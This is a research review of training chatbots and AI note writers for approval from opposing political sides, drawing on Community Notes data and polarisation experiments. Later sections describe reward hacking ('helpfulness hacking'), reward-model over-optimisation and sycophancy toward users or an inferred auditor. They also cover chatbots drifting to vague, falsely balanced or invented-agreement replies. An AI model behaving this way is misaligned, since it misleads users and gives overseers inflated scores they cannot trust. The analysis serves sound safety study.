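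By these averages, AI notes did better than human notes with both sides, but their share of "helpful" ratings was 6.5 percentage points higher on the left than on the right. For human notes, the share was almost the same on both sides. A developer would still choose the AI notes to raise the lower side's approval, but would choose the human notes if equality were the only goal.

The division into three groups also hides differences within them. The researchers fitted a curve for the AI advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, at each value of a rater's viewpoint factor f, where negative values lean left and positive values lean right:

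AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage is 0.10 for both a centrist rater (f = 0) and a left-leaning one (f = −0.5), but only 0.01 for a right-leaning one (f = 0.5). It becomes negative above about f = 0.55, so the curve implies that strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes. On the left, it does not become negative until about f = −1. These values are only approximate at the extremes because they depend on the shape of the curve the researchers chose.

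The choice of sources might explain some of the difference. The AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as human writers did, and right-leaning raters may trust these outlets less. X also labels AI notes, so raters' attitudes to AI could have affected their ratings. The study did not test either explanation.

Raters more often said the AI notes cited good sources (58% against 51% for human notes on the same posts) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But they also more often said the AI note was not needed (37% against 26%), often because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

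The advantage was smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time. When their ratings differed, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time. When every post counted equally, the AI note had the higher overall score in only 46% of comparisons. The AI notes were therefore about as acceptable as human notes or somewhat more acceptable, depending on how they were compared.

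### Why do the display rates disagree?

In the MIT study, X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found the opposite in seven months of data from the whole platform.

| | MIT study | R Street Institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI writers | 1 | 24 |
| AI notes | 1,614 | 31,464 |
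| Human notes | 1,332, on the same posts | About 392,000, on any post |
| AI notes displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which posts the human notes were about. People can write a note on any post, including posts that hardly anyone sees, and nearly 80% of human notes in R Street's data never got a clear verdict from raters. AI writers can choose only posts that users have already flagged in some way. The MIT study counted only human notes on posts that its AI writer had also chosen, and these succeeded twice as often as human notes in general.

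X also encourages AI writers to choose posts carefully. Miller and colleagues explain that X limits how many notes each AI writer can publish per day based on its "hit rate", the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% up to 500. The most successful AI writers therefore contribute the most notes to R Street's average.

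Timing affects the MIT comparison in the other direction. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the Community Notes algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

The gap nearly disappears in fairer comparisons. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. Among notes written on the same post within an hour of each other, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

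R Street also calculated that, among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. This excludes notes that too few people rated, but it still compares notes on different posts. On political topics, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. That is encouraging for bridging, but AI writers may have chosen political posts with clearer factual errors.

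*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined 19,146 versions of Collaborative Notes, which an AI revises in response to raters. The revisions generally raised the notes' bridging scores, although not at every step. Yet X displayed these notes less often than notes written only by humans or only by AI, largely because too few people rated them.

### Has training raised approval on both sides?

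None of these results show how training affects ratings from opposing groups, because Stray and colleagues used a prompt, Westwood and his co-authors used a neutrality instruction, and the MIT writer used models without special training.

CN Grok is still the closest case, but the success of X's AI writer also depends on the rest of the system. On a random 10% of posts, X let the writer submit a note from the standard model alongside CN Grok's, as long as both had passed the filters. Comparing each side's ratings of these pairs would show whether CN Grok's training led to more acceptable notes, at least among those that passed the filters, although the two models' different prompts would complicate the comparison. Miller and colleagues instead compare the whole system with other writers.

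Other training results do not settle whether opposing sides approve of the replies. Phan and colleagues used AI judges instead of human raters, and DeepMind's systems wrote for small groups whose opinions they had been given.

No published study seems to have shown that training a general chatbot on ratings from opposing groups raises both sides' approval of its replies. Such training would be worthwhile only if it did better than a good prompt, which already gets approval scores of 0.68 and 0.69 from the two sides. The scores for one-sided replies suggest limited room for improvement on the average issue. Matching the approval each side gives its own arguments would add only about 0.06 on each side. There is more room for improvement on issues such as abortion, and on charged questions, where the default replies do worse.

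## Do approved replies make people less hostile to the other side?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether approved replies make people less hostile to the other side. Stray and colleagues asked people about the reply and the model, but not about their feelings towards the other side. Other researchers have measured hostility before and after political conversations with chatbots. A few minutes of conversation can reduce hostility, but most of the effect disappears within weeks. The conversations that reduce it most are also not the ones people find most satisfying.

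### How researchers measure hostility

Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer. People rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100, and their score is the rating they give their own party minus the rating they give the other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found that American partisans rated their own party 74 on average and the other party 27, a gap of about 47 points.

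This gap can shrink without any fall in hostility. If someone's rating of their own party drops from 74 to 69, the gap narrows by five points, even though they dislike the other party as much as before. Looking at each rating separately is therefore important.

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, also measured behaviour. They had 1,069 people talk for five minutes either to a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party or to one that debated cats versus dogs. Participants then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and thinking about their own death for three minutes, and they had to do whichever they chose. In the first group, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% in the second (p = 0.025). The difference is small, but a choice that people have to act on is harder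 to dismiss as politeness than a survey answer is.

The tone of a text is a poor substitute for either measure, because people who write politely may still dislike each other. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that comments written with AI help can reinforce people's political views while containing fewer insults.

### When a chatbot defies party expectations

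Kim and colleagues suspected that political conversations reduce polarisation most when they contradict what people expect of each party. In September 2025, they asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and describe their position. Each participant then exchanged up to four messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a member of one of the parties. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot speaking as a Republican who also opposed them.

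The table compares three of the conversations with the fourth, in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with them. Satisfaction and willingness are on five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Gap between warmth towards own and other party | Satisfaction | Willingness to discuss politics with that party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
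| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

A member of the other party who agreed with the participant narrowed the gap most, by 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 7.0), or 11% of its original size. Most of this came from a 4.3-point rise in warmth towards the other party. A member of the participant's own party who disagreed narrowed the gap by 3.1 points (1.5 to 4.8), but mainly by making people feel colder towards their own party. That counts as lower affective polarisation, but it isn't the reduction in hostility a developer would want.

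The result for a disagreeing member of the other party is less reliable. It disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance, and they suspect it came partly from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil.

None of the conversations made people's positions on the issue noticeably more moderate or more extreme. A chatbot can therefore reduce hostility without persuading anyone, which is what advocates of bridging hope for. However, every participant talked to a partisan chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the agreeable chatbot increasing hostility rather than the others reducing it.

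### Why user satisfaction is a risky reward

People were most satisfied when a chatbot representing their own party agreed with them, but this conversation did the least to reduce polarisation. They were also more willing to have similar discussions again. This comparison is less fair because the question was about talking to the party the chatbot represented, and most people would probably rather talk to their own party however the conversation went.

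Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to have each of the four conversations, and a developer trains it with user satisfaction as the reward and a penalty strength of 0.1. By the formula that relates rewards to a trained chatbot's behaviour, it would then agree as a member of the user's own party 94% of the time. Compared with a chatbot that always did this, it would narrow the gap by an average of 2.9 points before training and 0.3 points after.

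Chatbots don't normally claim to belong to a party, but a sycophantic one may have a similar appeal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

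Satisfaction and lower hostility can go together, though. The conversation that reduced polarisation most was also the second most satisfying, only 0.28 points behind the most satisfying one. A developer who gave some weight to both outcomes could choose it. Training on approval from both sides would also discourage flattery, but it could still favour a reply that everyone likes but changes nobody's feelings.

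### Arguing with a chatbot

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether arguing for a position you disagree with, as some classroom debates require, reduces hostility to the other side. They had 469 Americans argue with a GPT-5.1 chatbot about an issue such as postal voting, and another 58 write an essay alone. Within each group, some people argued for their own view and others against it. The researchers measured hostility as the difference between people's ratings of those who agreed with them on the issue and those who did not.

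In the table, d is the size of a difference relative to the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Reduction in hostility | Shift towards the opposing opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for one's own view instead of against it, both with the chatbot | d = 0.21, p = 0.008 | d = 0.20, p = 0.021 |
| Chatbot instead of writing alone, for one's own view | d = 0.33, p = 0.058 | d = 0.43, p = 0.017 |
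| Chatbot instead of writing alone, against one's own view | No benefit (d = 0.08, p = 0.681) | No reliable difference |

Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who argued for their own view became less hostile than people who argued against it. The researchers also predicted that talking to the chatbot would reduce hostility more than writing alone, averaged over both kinds of argument, but the results did not support this. The chatbot may have helped people who argued for their own view, but the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.058), especially as the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Only 58 people wrote alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

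This is probably because the chatbot always argued against the participant's assigned position. People who argued for their own view heard the other side's case, while people who argued against it heard an eloquent defence of what they already believed. The second group also reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had written the same kind of essay alone (d = 0.53, p = 0.024). For the first group, the chatbot increased this understanding (d = 0.74, p < 0.001). In both this experiment and Kim and colleagues', a chatbot that backed the user's own opinion from a familiar position did little good.

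The comparison slightly understates the effect of arguing against one's own view, because 17.3% of the people told to do so did not follow the instruction. Hostility among people assigned to argue against their own view also fell more in a cooperative discussion than in a debate (d = 0.26, p = 0.021). Tone made no significant difference for people who argued for their own view.

Lower hostility did not bring greater support for democracy. Among people who argued for their own view, support for democratic norms fell relative to writing alone (d = 0.35, p = 0.024). This result may overstate the decline, because 44% of all participants started with the highest possible score and could not go up. Kim and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices, which was already low.

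### Better wording between opponents

A chatbot can also help opponents talk to each other. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 people each chatted online with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested rewordings of one person's messages. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, or were simply more polite. People could ignore the suggestions but accepted about two thirds of them.

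The partner, who received the reworded messages, benefited most. When the assistant had made at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected than people in chats without the assistant. They also scored 2.5 points higher on respect for people who disagree with them about guns. That difference was about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions, but fewer than half of the participants had chats that long.

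People who received the suggestions did not rate their own conversations higher, but their respect for opponents rose about as much as their partners' did. A reward based on the user's rating of the conversation would not have reflected this benefit. The assistant caused no additional change in anyone's views on gun policy. Respect for opponents is a closer measure of hostility than approval of a reply, but people can respect an opponent's right to an opinion and still dislike them.

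### When opinions converge

The Habermas Machine, which writes statements for small groups, brought people's opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on the smaller side of an issue from the share on the larger side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. The average score rose by about eight points after deliberation, and in one set of experiments the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge, so the mediation seems to have mattered.

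Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, and on some issues they did not move. In the online citizens' assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit stayed the same.

Chooi and colleagues describe the convergence as "decreasing polarization", which is accurate for opinions, but the experiments did not measure hostility, and one can change without the other. Kim and colleagues reduced hostility without moving opinions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes of opinion could explain only 15% of the advantage of arguing for one's own view. It also seems possible to change opinions with little effect on hostility. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which a chatbot made people's opinions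 more moderate but had only a modest impact on affective polarisation. The effect on opinions was weaker after a month.

### What remains after weeks?

Four of these research teams contacted participants again.

| Study | Immediate effect | Delay | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | 9.8 points more warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 1.0 point (p = 0.16) |
| Zhu and colleagues, arguing for one's own view | Hostility down by about 0.3 standard deviations | 2 weeks | Reduction gone |
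| Kim and colleagues, agreeing member of the other party | Gap 5.3 points narrower | At least 4 weeks | 1.2 points (p = 0.27) |
| Argyle and colleagues, partners | 2.5 to 6 points more respect for opponents | Nearly 3 months | No evidence of an effect |

The result from Zhu and colleagues is the hardest to interpret, because the second session covered a different issue and so its questions were about different opponents. People who had argued against their own view became slightly more inclined to consider other perspectives during the two weeks between sessions (d = 0.17, p = 0.029). This could be a delayed benefit, but a third of the participants had dropped out, and too few of the essay writers returned for a good comparison.

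In the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot that either played a Republican or debated cats versus dogs. A week later, many people rated Republicans near zero, which makes averages less informative. A rank-based analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained (p = 0.009), mostly among the strongest partisans.

One short conversation has little lasting effect, which is unsurprising given that people encounter partisan news every day. But people may use a chatbot for years, and none of these experiments tested regular use over months. The effects could build up with regular use, or fade as people get used to the chatbot.

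### What would developers have to record?

To train for lower hostility, developers would need to ask people how warmly they feel towards each side before the conversation, immediately afterwards and at least a month later. They would also need to assign people to different chatbots at random. Otherwise, they could not tell whether a chatbot had made its users less hostile or had attracted less hostile users.

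Testing whether replies make people less hostile costs far more than collecting ratings of the replies. Lira Luttges and colleagues had 924 people in their one-week follow-up and could not reliably detect a one-point difference in average warmth. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,700 people at the follow-up, and so about 4,400 at the start. If each spent 15 minutes in the first session at $24 an hour, the rate that Zhu and colleagues paid, that session alone would cost about $26,000 for a single comparison between two kinds of conversation. Stray and colleagues, by contrast, needed only about 19 people to rate each reply.

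Developers can't realistically measure the effect of every reply on hostility. They could instead train on approval from both sides, then run an experiment to check whether people who use the new chatbot become less hostile than people who use the old one. If approval rises but hostility does not fall, approval is the wrong reward for reducing hostility.

Recording what people believe about the other side would also be useful. In another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 500 people estimated the other party's views on environmentally friendly products before and after talking for ten minutes with a chatbot that represented that party. Their estimates became more accurate, and people whose estimates improved more also tended to become warmer toward the party. This does not prove that accuracy caused the warmth, but accuracy is worth measuring anyway. Kim and colleagues had their chatbots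 agree with participants regardless of what most members of the party think, and participants considered the chatbots with unexpected views less representative. A chatbot trained only to increase warmth could learn to invent agreement in the same way, and comparing users' beliefs with survey data would reveal it.

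## Does optimising for agreement distort what a system says?

People can approve of a reply that is wrong, or so vague that it hardly answers the question. Approval from both sides is a reasonable aim on a question of value, such as whether a city should move part of its police budget, but it is a riskier aim when the question has a factual answer that one side disputes.

### An accurate reply and a vague one

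Suppose a user asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. A chatbot could say yes and explain the evidence, or it could say that the climate is complicated, that many things affect it and that research continues. People who accept the scientific consensus give the accurate reply an approval score of 0.9, and an equally large group who reject the consensus give it 0.35. Both groups give the vague reply 0.6.

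| Rule | Accurate reply | Vague reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.315 | 0.36 |

The accurate reply scores slightly higher on the average, but the vague reply scores higher on the minimum and the product. The vague reply also wins under maximum equal approval, because each reply is better for one group and both groups approve of the vague reply equally. Under the welfare functions that range from the average to the minimum, the vague reply wins once the inequality aversion α exceeds about 0.39.

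Training can turn these differences into large changes in behaviour. Suppose a developer uses the scores as rewards with a penalty strength of 0.1, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to write either reply. Training on the minimum would make the vague reply about 12 times as likely as the accurate one. Training on the average would make the accurate reply only 1.3 times as likely as the vague one, so the chatbot would still write the vague reply 44% of the time.

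The result also depends on which other replies the chatbot can write. A third reply might give the same answer as the accurate one, explain how scientists ruled out the sun as the cause, and add that accepting that answer does not commit anyone to a particular climate policy. If it scored 0.85 and 0.62, it would beat the vague reply under every rule. Bridging therefore favours vagueness only when no accurate reply appeals enough to the sceptical group. If people object to the conclusion itself, better wording may not help much.

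### Do opponents catch false claims?

Training for agreement could also produce false replies, which would be worse than vague ones. Li and colleagues, who proposed training language models on Community Notes ratings, warn of this risk and call it "helpfulness hacking". If raters sometimes find inaccurate notes helpful, a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores can learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. The risk could grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

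Something similar has happened in training for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. For some conversations, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. With two open Llama models, this moved opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

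The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made the Llama models more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive.

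This is evidence by analogy, because the reward was a change in one person's opinion. Bridging requires approval from people on both sides, some of whom have a motive to look for errors. Stray and colleagues expect this motive to protect accuracy. They argue that people will not approve of misleading arguments from the other side, so a reply that needs everyone's approval has to avoid them. They cite a 2025 study by Martel and others in which a similarly partisan process worked well for crowdsourced fact-checking, but they leave testing this in chatbots to future research.

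The argument works when a false claim hurts one side and people on that side can recognise that it is false. Suppose a reply about police funding includes a made-up statistic that murders halved in cities that cut their police budgets. Opponents of the cuts are likely to doubt it and rate the reply lower, so training on the minimum rating would discourage the fabrication.

But opponents may also object to a true statistic that hurts their case. The climate sceptics in the example gave a low rating to an accurate reply, and a developer can't tell from the rating whether they were objecting to a falsehood. The developer could ask people who object which claim they doubt, have someone check it, and count the objection against the reply only if the claim is wrong or misleading.

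Partisan scrutiny also fails when both sides make the same mistake. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged the truthfulness of politicians' statements. The participants' political affiliation had no clear effect on their errors, but they overestimated the truthfulness of statements from the Australian Labor Party. A bridging score could not correct such an error, because raters on both sides would approve of the same false statements. A chatbot might also learn to write comforting falsehoods, such as the claim that experts consider both approaches to policing equally effective.

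Li and colleagues suggest using AI to help raters notice errors. One model would argue against a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, and another would defend it. The rater would then judge the argument instead of starting from scratch. Both models could still miss the same error, but raters would depend less on how convincing the note sounds.

Evidence from Community Notes is mildly reassuring. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false claim about a batch of 24,000 votes with none for the candidate Spencer Pratt. X's AI tool drafted a note that confirmed the numbers in a screenshot but did not check the claim behind them. The note did not win enough support across viewpoints for X to display it, and the tool later corrected it. However, accurate notes on the claim also had trouble reaching consensus.

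Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, asked ten people to judge 160 notes, half from before X introduced its bridging algorithm and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average for helpfulness (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The sample was small, and participants judged helpfulness, not accuracy.

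### False balance and evasion

Training for approval from both sides could also teach a chatbot to present climate sceptics' case and the scientific case as if the evidence supported them equally. In Stray and colleagues' study, complaints of false balance were more common among people who disliked a two-sided reply (10%) than among those who disliked a default reply (6%). But people disliked two-sided replies less often, so the complaint occurred in about 0.4% of ratings of each kind.

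Complaints about evasion follow a similar pattern. The table shows how often each complaint appeared among people who disliked a reply.

| Complaint | Two-sided replies | Default replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or incoherent | 20% | 10% |
| Generic | 18% | 15% |
| Did not answer the question | 18% | 15% |

With only about 150 disliked two-sided replies, the three-point differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in clarity is probably real. The reasons people gave for liking replies also suggest that balance has a downside. Only 3% of those who liked a two-sided reply praised its evidence, and 9% praised it for taking a reasoned position, compared with 10% and 20% of those who liked a default reply.

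We can learn little about factual questions from these complaints, because the study deliberately used issues that depend on values. Readers also won't complain of false balance unless they believe that the evidence favours one side, so people who know nothing about climate science might consider an evenly divided reply fair.

One safeguard is a helpfulness floor that a reply must reach before its approval counts. For the climate question, a judge could check whether the reply states the main cause. The vague reply would fail, and the developer could choose the remaining reply with the highest minimum approval.

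The helpfulness floor has to suit the question. Phan and colleagues used a judge that penalises replies without a conclusion, which would suit the question about global warming but not one about abortion. A detailed reply could also meet the floor while misrepresenting the balance of evidence, so developers would need a separate check for accuracy.

### Who decides which questions are factual?

Developers could avoid some of these problems by training for approval only on questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and not on questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

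Most political questions have both a factual part and a value part. For example, a proposal to move money from police to mental-health care raises the factual question of whether emergency responses would slow, and the value question of how much delay is acceptable in return for better care. A reply could follow the evidence on the first question and aim for both sides' approval on the second.

Stray and colleagues doubt that facts can be neatly separated from values. People have different values about which sources to trust, and learning about a policy's consequences can change what they want. The researchers suspect that most apparent disputes over facts are really disputes over sources and interpretation. But some answers are much better supported than others, so a chatbot that treats every disputed fact as a matter of opinion would mislead its users.

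Someone has to decide which claims count as fact and which as opinion. If a company's staff decide, their politics may influence which claims they consider settled. A language model may have its own slant. If the two sides have to agree, either can block an unwelcome fact by calling it an opinion. The classification can also change over time. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) points out that a factual issue can become political, as climate change did, and that a political issue can stop being controversial.

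Every arrangement requires this judgement, but developers can make it visible. A company could publish the claims it treats as settled, with the evidence for each, and let people on either side challenge them. Critics could then dispute a particular claim instead of inferring the company's position from thousands of replies.

### Does training for accuracy favour one side?

A developer could also train a reward model to give true statements higher scores than false ones. When Fulay and colleagues tried this, most of their reward models also gave left-leaning political statements higher scores than right-leaning ones.

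The researchers trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, on four sets of true and false statements about science, everyday facts and other subjects, giving 12 combinations of model and data. They then tested the reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left. Existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left.

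The researchers tested two possible explanations for the lean. One was that the training data contained political claims. They found such content in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The other was that the true statements shared a style with left-leaning ones, such as using fewer negative words. To check, they trained a very simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, so style does not explain most of the result.

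Another possibility is that the models learned to associate certain facts with certain politics from their pretraining text, before reward training began. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces reward models' values to pretraining.

The result does not show that left-leaning positions are more often true. Many of the statements expressed political positions that no fact-check could settle. The models trained on truth leaned left most strongly on labour unions, but they preferred conservative statements on the death penalty and taxes. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs and may have made one side's statements more convincing.

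Later research has mostly tested chatbots instead of reward models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice questionnaire and found that models, especially large ones, favoured left-leaning parties. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar leftward shift with model size across 14 languages. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias were often unstable. Even so, models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than those without such training.

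*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left-wing lean is unavoidable because the aims of alignment overlap with left-wing principles. But some of the apparent lean may be sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but moved sharply to the right when the question seemed to come from a conservative Republican. Shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The models may have been answering by default as if the person testing them were left-leaning, although models that start on the left also have more room to move right.

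Sycophancy towards an asker can't easily explain the results from Fulay and colleagues, because their reward models scored statements without any information about who was asking. Their finding still needs to be tested on current models. Before using a reward model meant to reward accuracy, a developer could have it score true statements that conservatives tend to dislike and true statements that liberals tend to dislike. If it scores the first group higher, it is rewarding something other than accuracy.

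### Blandness

Training a chatbot for agreement can make its replies bland even when they remain accurate. Any vivid example or firm judgement may put somebody off, so a chatbot that loses reward whenever one side's approval falls may learn to leave them out. Li and colleagues worry that AI-written notes will converge on an "optimally inoffensive" style and crowd out more expressive human writing.

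Such distortion would affect a large share of what readers see. AI's share of helpful notes is 53.6%, down from a peak of 58.8% in May 2026, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a website that tracks the public data.

The survey that compared 21 models with people in five countries found that models' replies are often similar even without training for agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues saw a possible sign of this too. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies helped by an average of 2.3 points with the open Llama models, but only 0.6 with leading companies' models. The researchers suggest that the companies' training had made the replies more consistent, so there was less difference between the options.

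There is also evidence that a reply can win agreement without being bland. According to the R Street Institute, 71.8% of "helpful" ratings for AI-written notes on X praised the note for addressing the claim directly, 6.4 percentage points more than for human-written notes. Raters who disliked a note were also less likely to call it opinionated or argumentative if an AI had written it. A plain, neutral tone may be what readers want from a correction. However, a chatbot answering an open question can avoid saying anything specific more easily than a note writer, who has a particular claim to correct.

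A simple version of the novelty reward that Li and colleagues propose would be

reward = predicted approval + λ · novelty

where λ is the weight on novelty. Suppose a chatbot can write three replies.

| Reply | Predicted approval | Novelty | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Specific, with a fresh example | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
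| Bizarre | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The specific reply scores highest when novelty has a small weight, but a larger weight favours the bizarre reply, even though people on both sides like it least. A developer could reduce this risk by rewarding novelty only among replies whose predicted approval is close to the best available. Novelty is also a poor measure of substance, since a chatbot could score well on it by expressing the same empty thought in an unusual way.

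### Accurate notes that nobody sees

A chatbot that can't satisfy both sides may give a vague reply, but Community Notes can display nothing. If both groups in the climate example counted equally and the global mean were 0.5, the accurate reply would have a note intercept of about 0.13 and the vague one 0.10. Both are far below the original threshold of 0.40, so X would show neither.

Most proposed notes stay hidden. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* shows 10.9% of about 2.2 million proposed notes as visible. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters had reached consensus on 11.5% of notes. A post can have several notes, but Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with proposed notes display one. Displayed notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most reposting has usually happened.

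These figures don't show how many hidden notes are accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024), a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about that year's US election. For 74% of them, users had proposed an accurate note that X was not displaying. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* examined false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% of a sample of widely seen posts received a visible note. Both figures predate AI note writers, which have been more successful than human writers on political topics.

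Disagreement is only one reason that notes are withheld. The R Street Institute found that 71.5% of the AI notes it examined had no verdict yet. About 7,000 of those had too few ratings, which leaves roughly 15,500, or about half of all the AI notes, held back by a filter for one-sided support. But support can be one-sided because people on the other side have not rated the note yet. The institute did not check how many of the withheld notes were accurate.

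A chatbot developer can easily fix a shortage of raters by paying people on both sides to judge the same replies, but real disagreement is harder to fix. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes with data on political divisions in 13 countries. They consider the lack of notes on polarising posts a consequence of the system's design. A rule that requires agreement will produce the fewest corrections on the subjects people disagree about most.

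A few raters can also remove a note that has already passed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that displayed notes often disappeared after negative ratings from a small group whose viewpoints differed from those of earlier supporters. Removing some of those notes may have been right. But *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from ever appearing. Training a chatbot on the minimum would create a similar weakness if a few members of one camp rated every accurate reply at zero.

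Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome can make this distortion worse. Since September 2022, new Community Notes contributors have been able to write notes only after their ratings match the system's eventual verdicts often enough. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters with minority viewpoints moved towards the majority after this change. The share of raters with minority viewpoints fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial topics received relatively fewer notes.

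The incentive is a plausible cause because early users, who had experienced the change of policy, shifted more than newcomers did, though other changes on the platform could have contributed. If raters hide their disagreement to gain privileges, a bridging algorithm will count conformity as consensus. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings the algorithm can predict from their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. Chatbot developers should likewise avoid paying raters for matching each other.

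ISD raises the possibility that people trust Community Notes partly because it rarely addresses controversial subjects. If so, displaying a larger number of accurate notes could reduce trust in the whole system. A chatbot company that measures success by trust on both sides might also be tempted to avoid difficult facts.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation would make many of these distortions worse. A reward model's predictions contain errors, so choosing the reply with the highest prediction favours replies whose predicted scores are too high. Suppose a chatbot writes many replies to a question, and the less satisfied side would give each of them 0.60. The reward model's predictions of that score have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will average about 0.69 among 16 replies and about 0.76 among 1,000, although the actual score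 is 0.60 in both cases.

Reinforcement learning can distort replies further because it changes what the chatbot writes. It may produce kinds of reply that no rater has judged. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour politeness may give a very high score to a reply with six polite acknowledgements and no answer. Predicted approval then keeps rising while real approval falls.

Developers could check whether replies to different questions start to sound alike, with more phrases such as "reasonable people disagree" and fewer names, figures and examples. They could also check whether raters' actual approval falls on one side first, which might happen if the reward model predicts that side's ratings less accurately. To measure approval, a developer could stop at several points during training, ask new raters from both sides to judge the latest replies, and keep the version with the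 highest actual approval from whichever side approves of it less.

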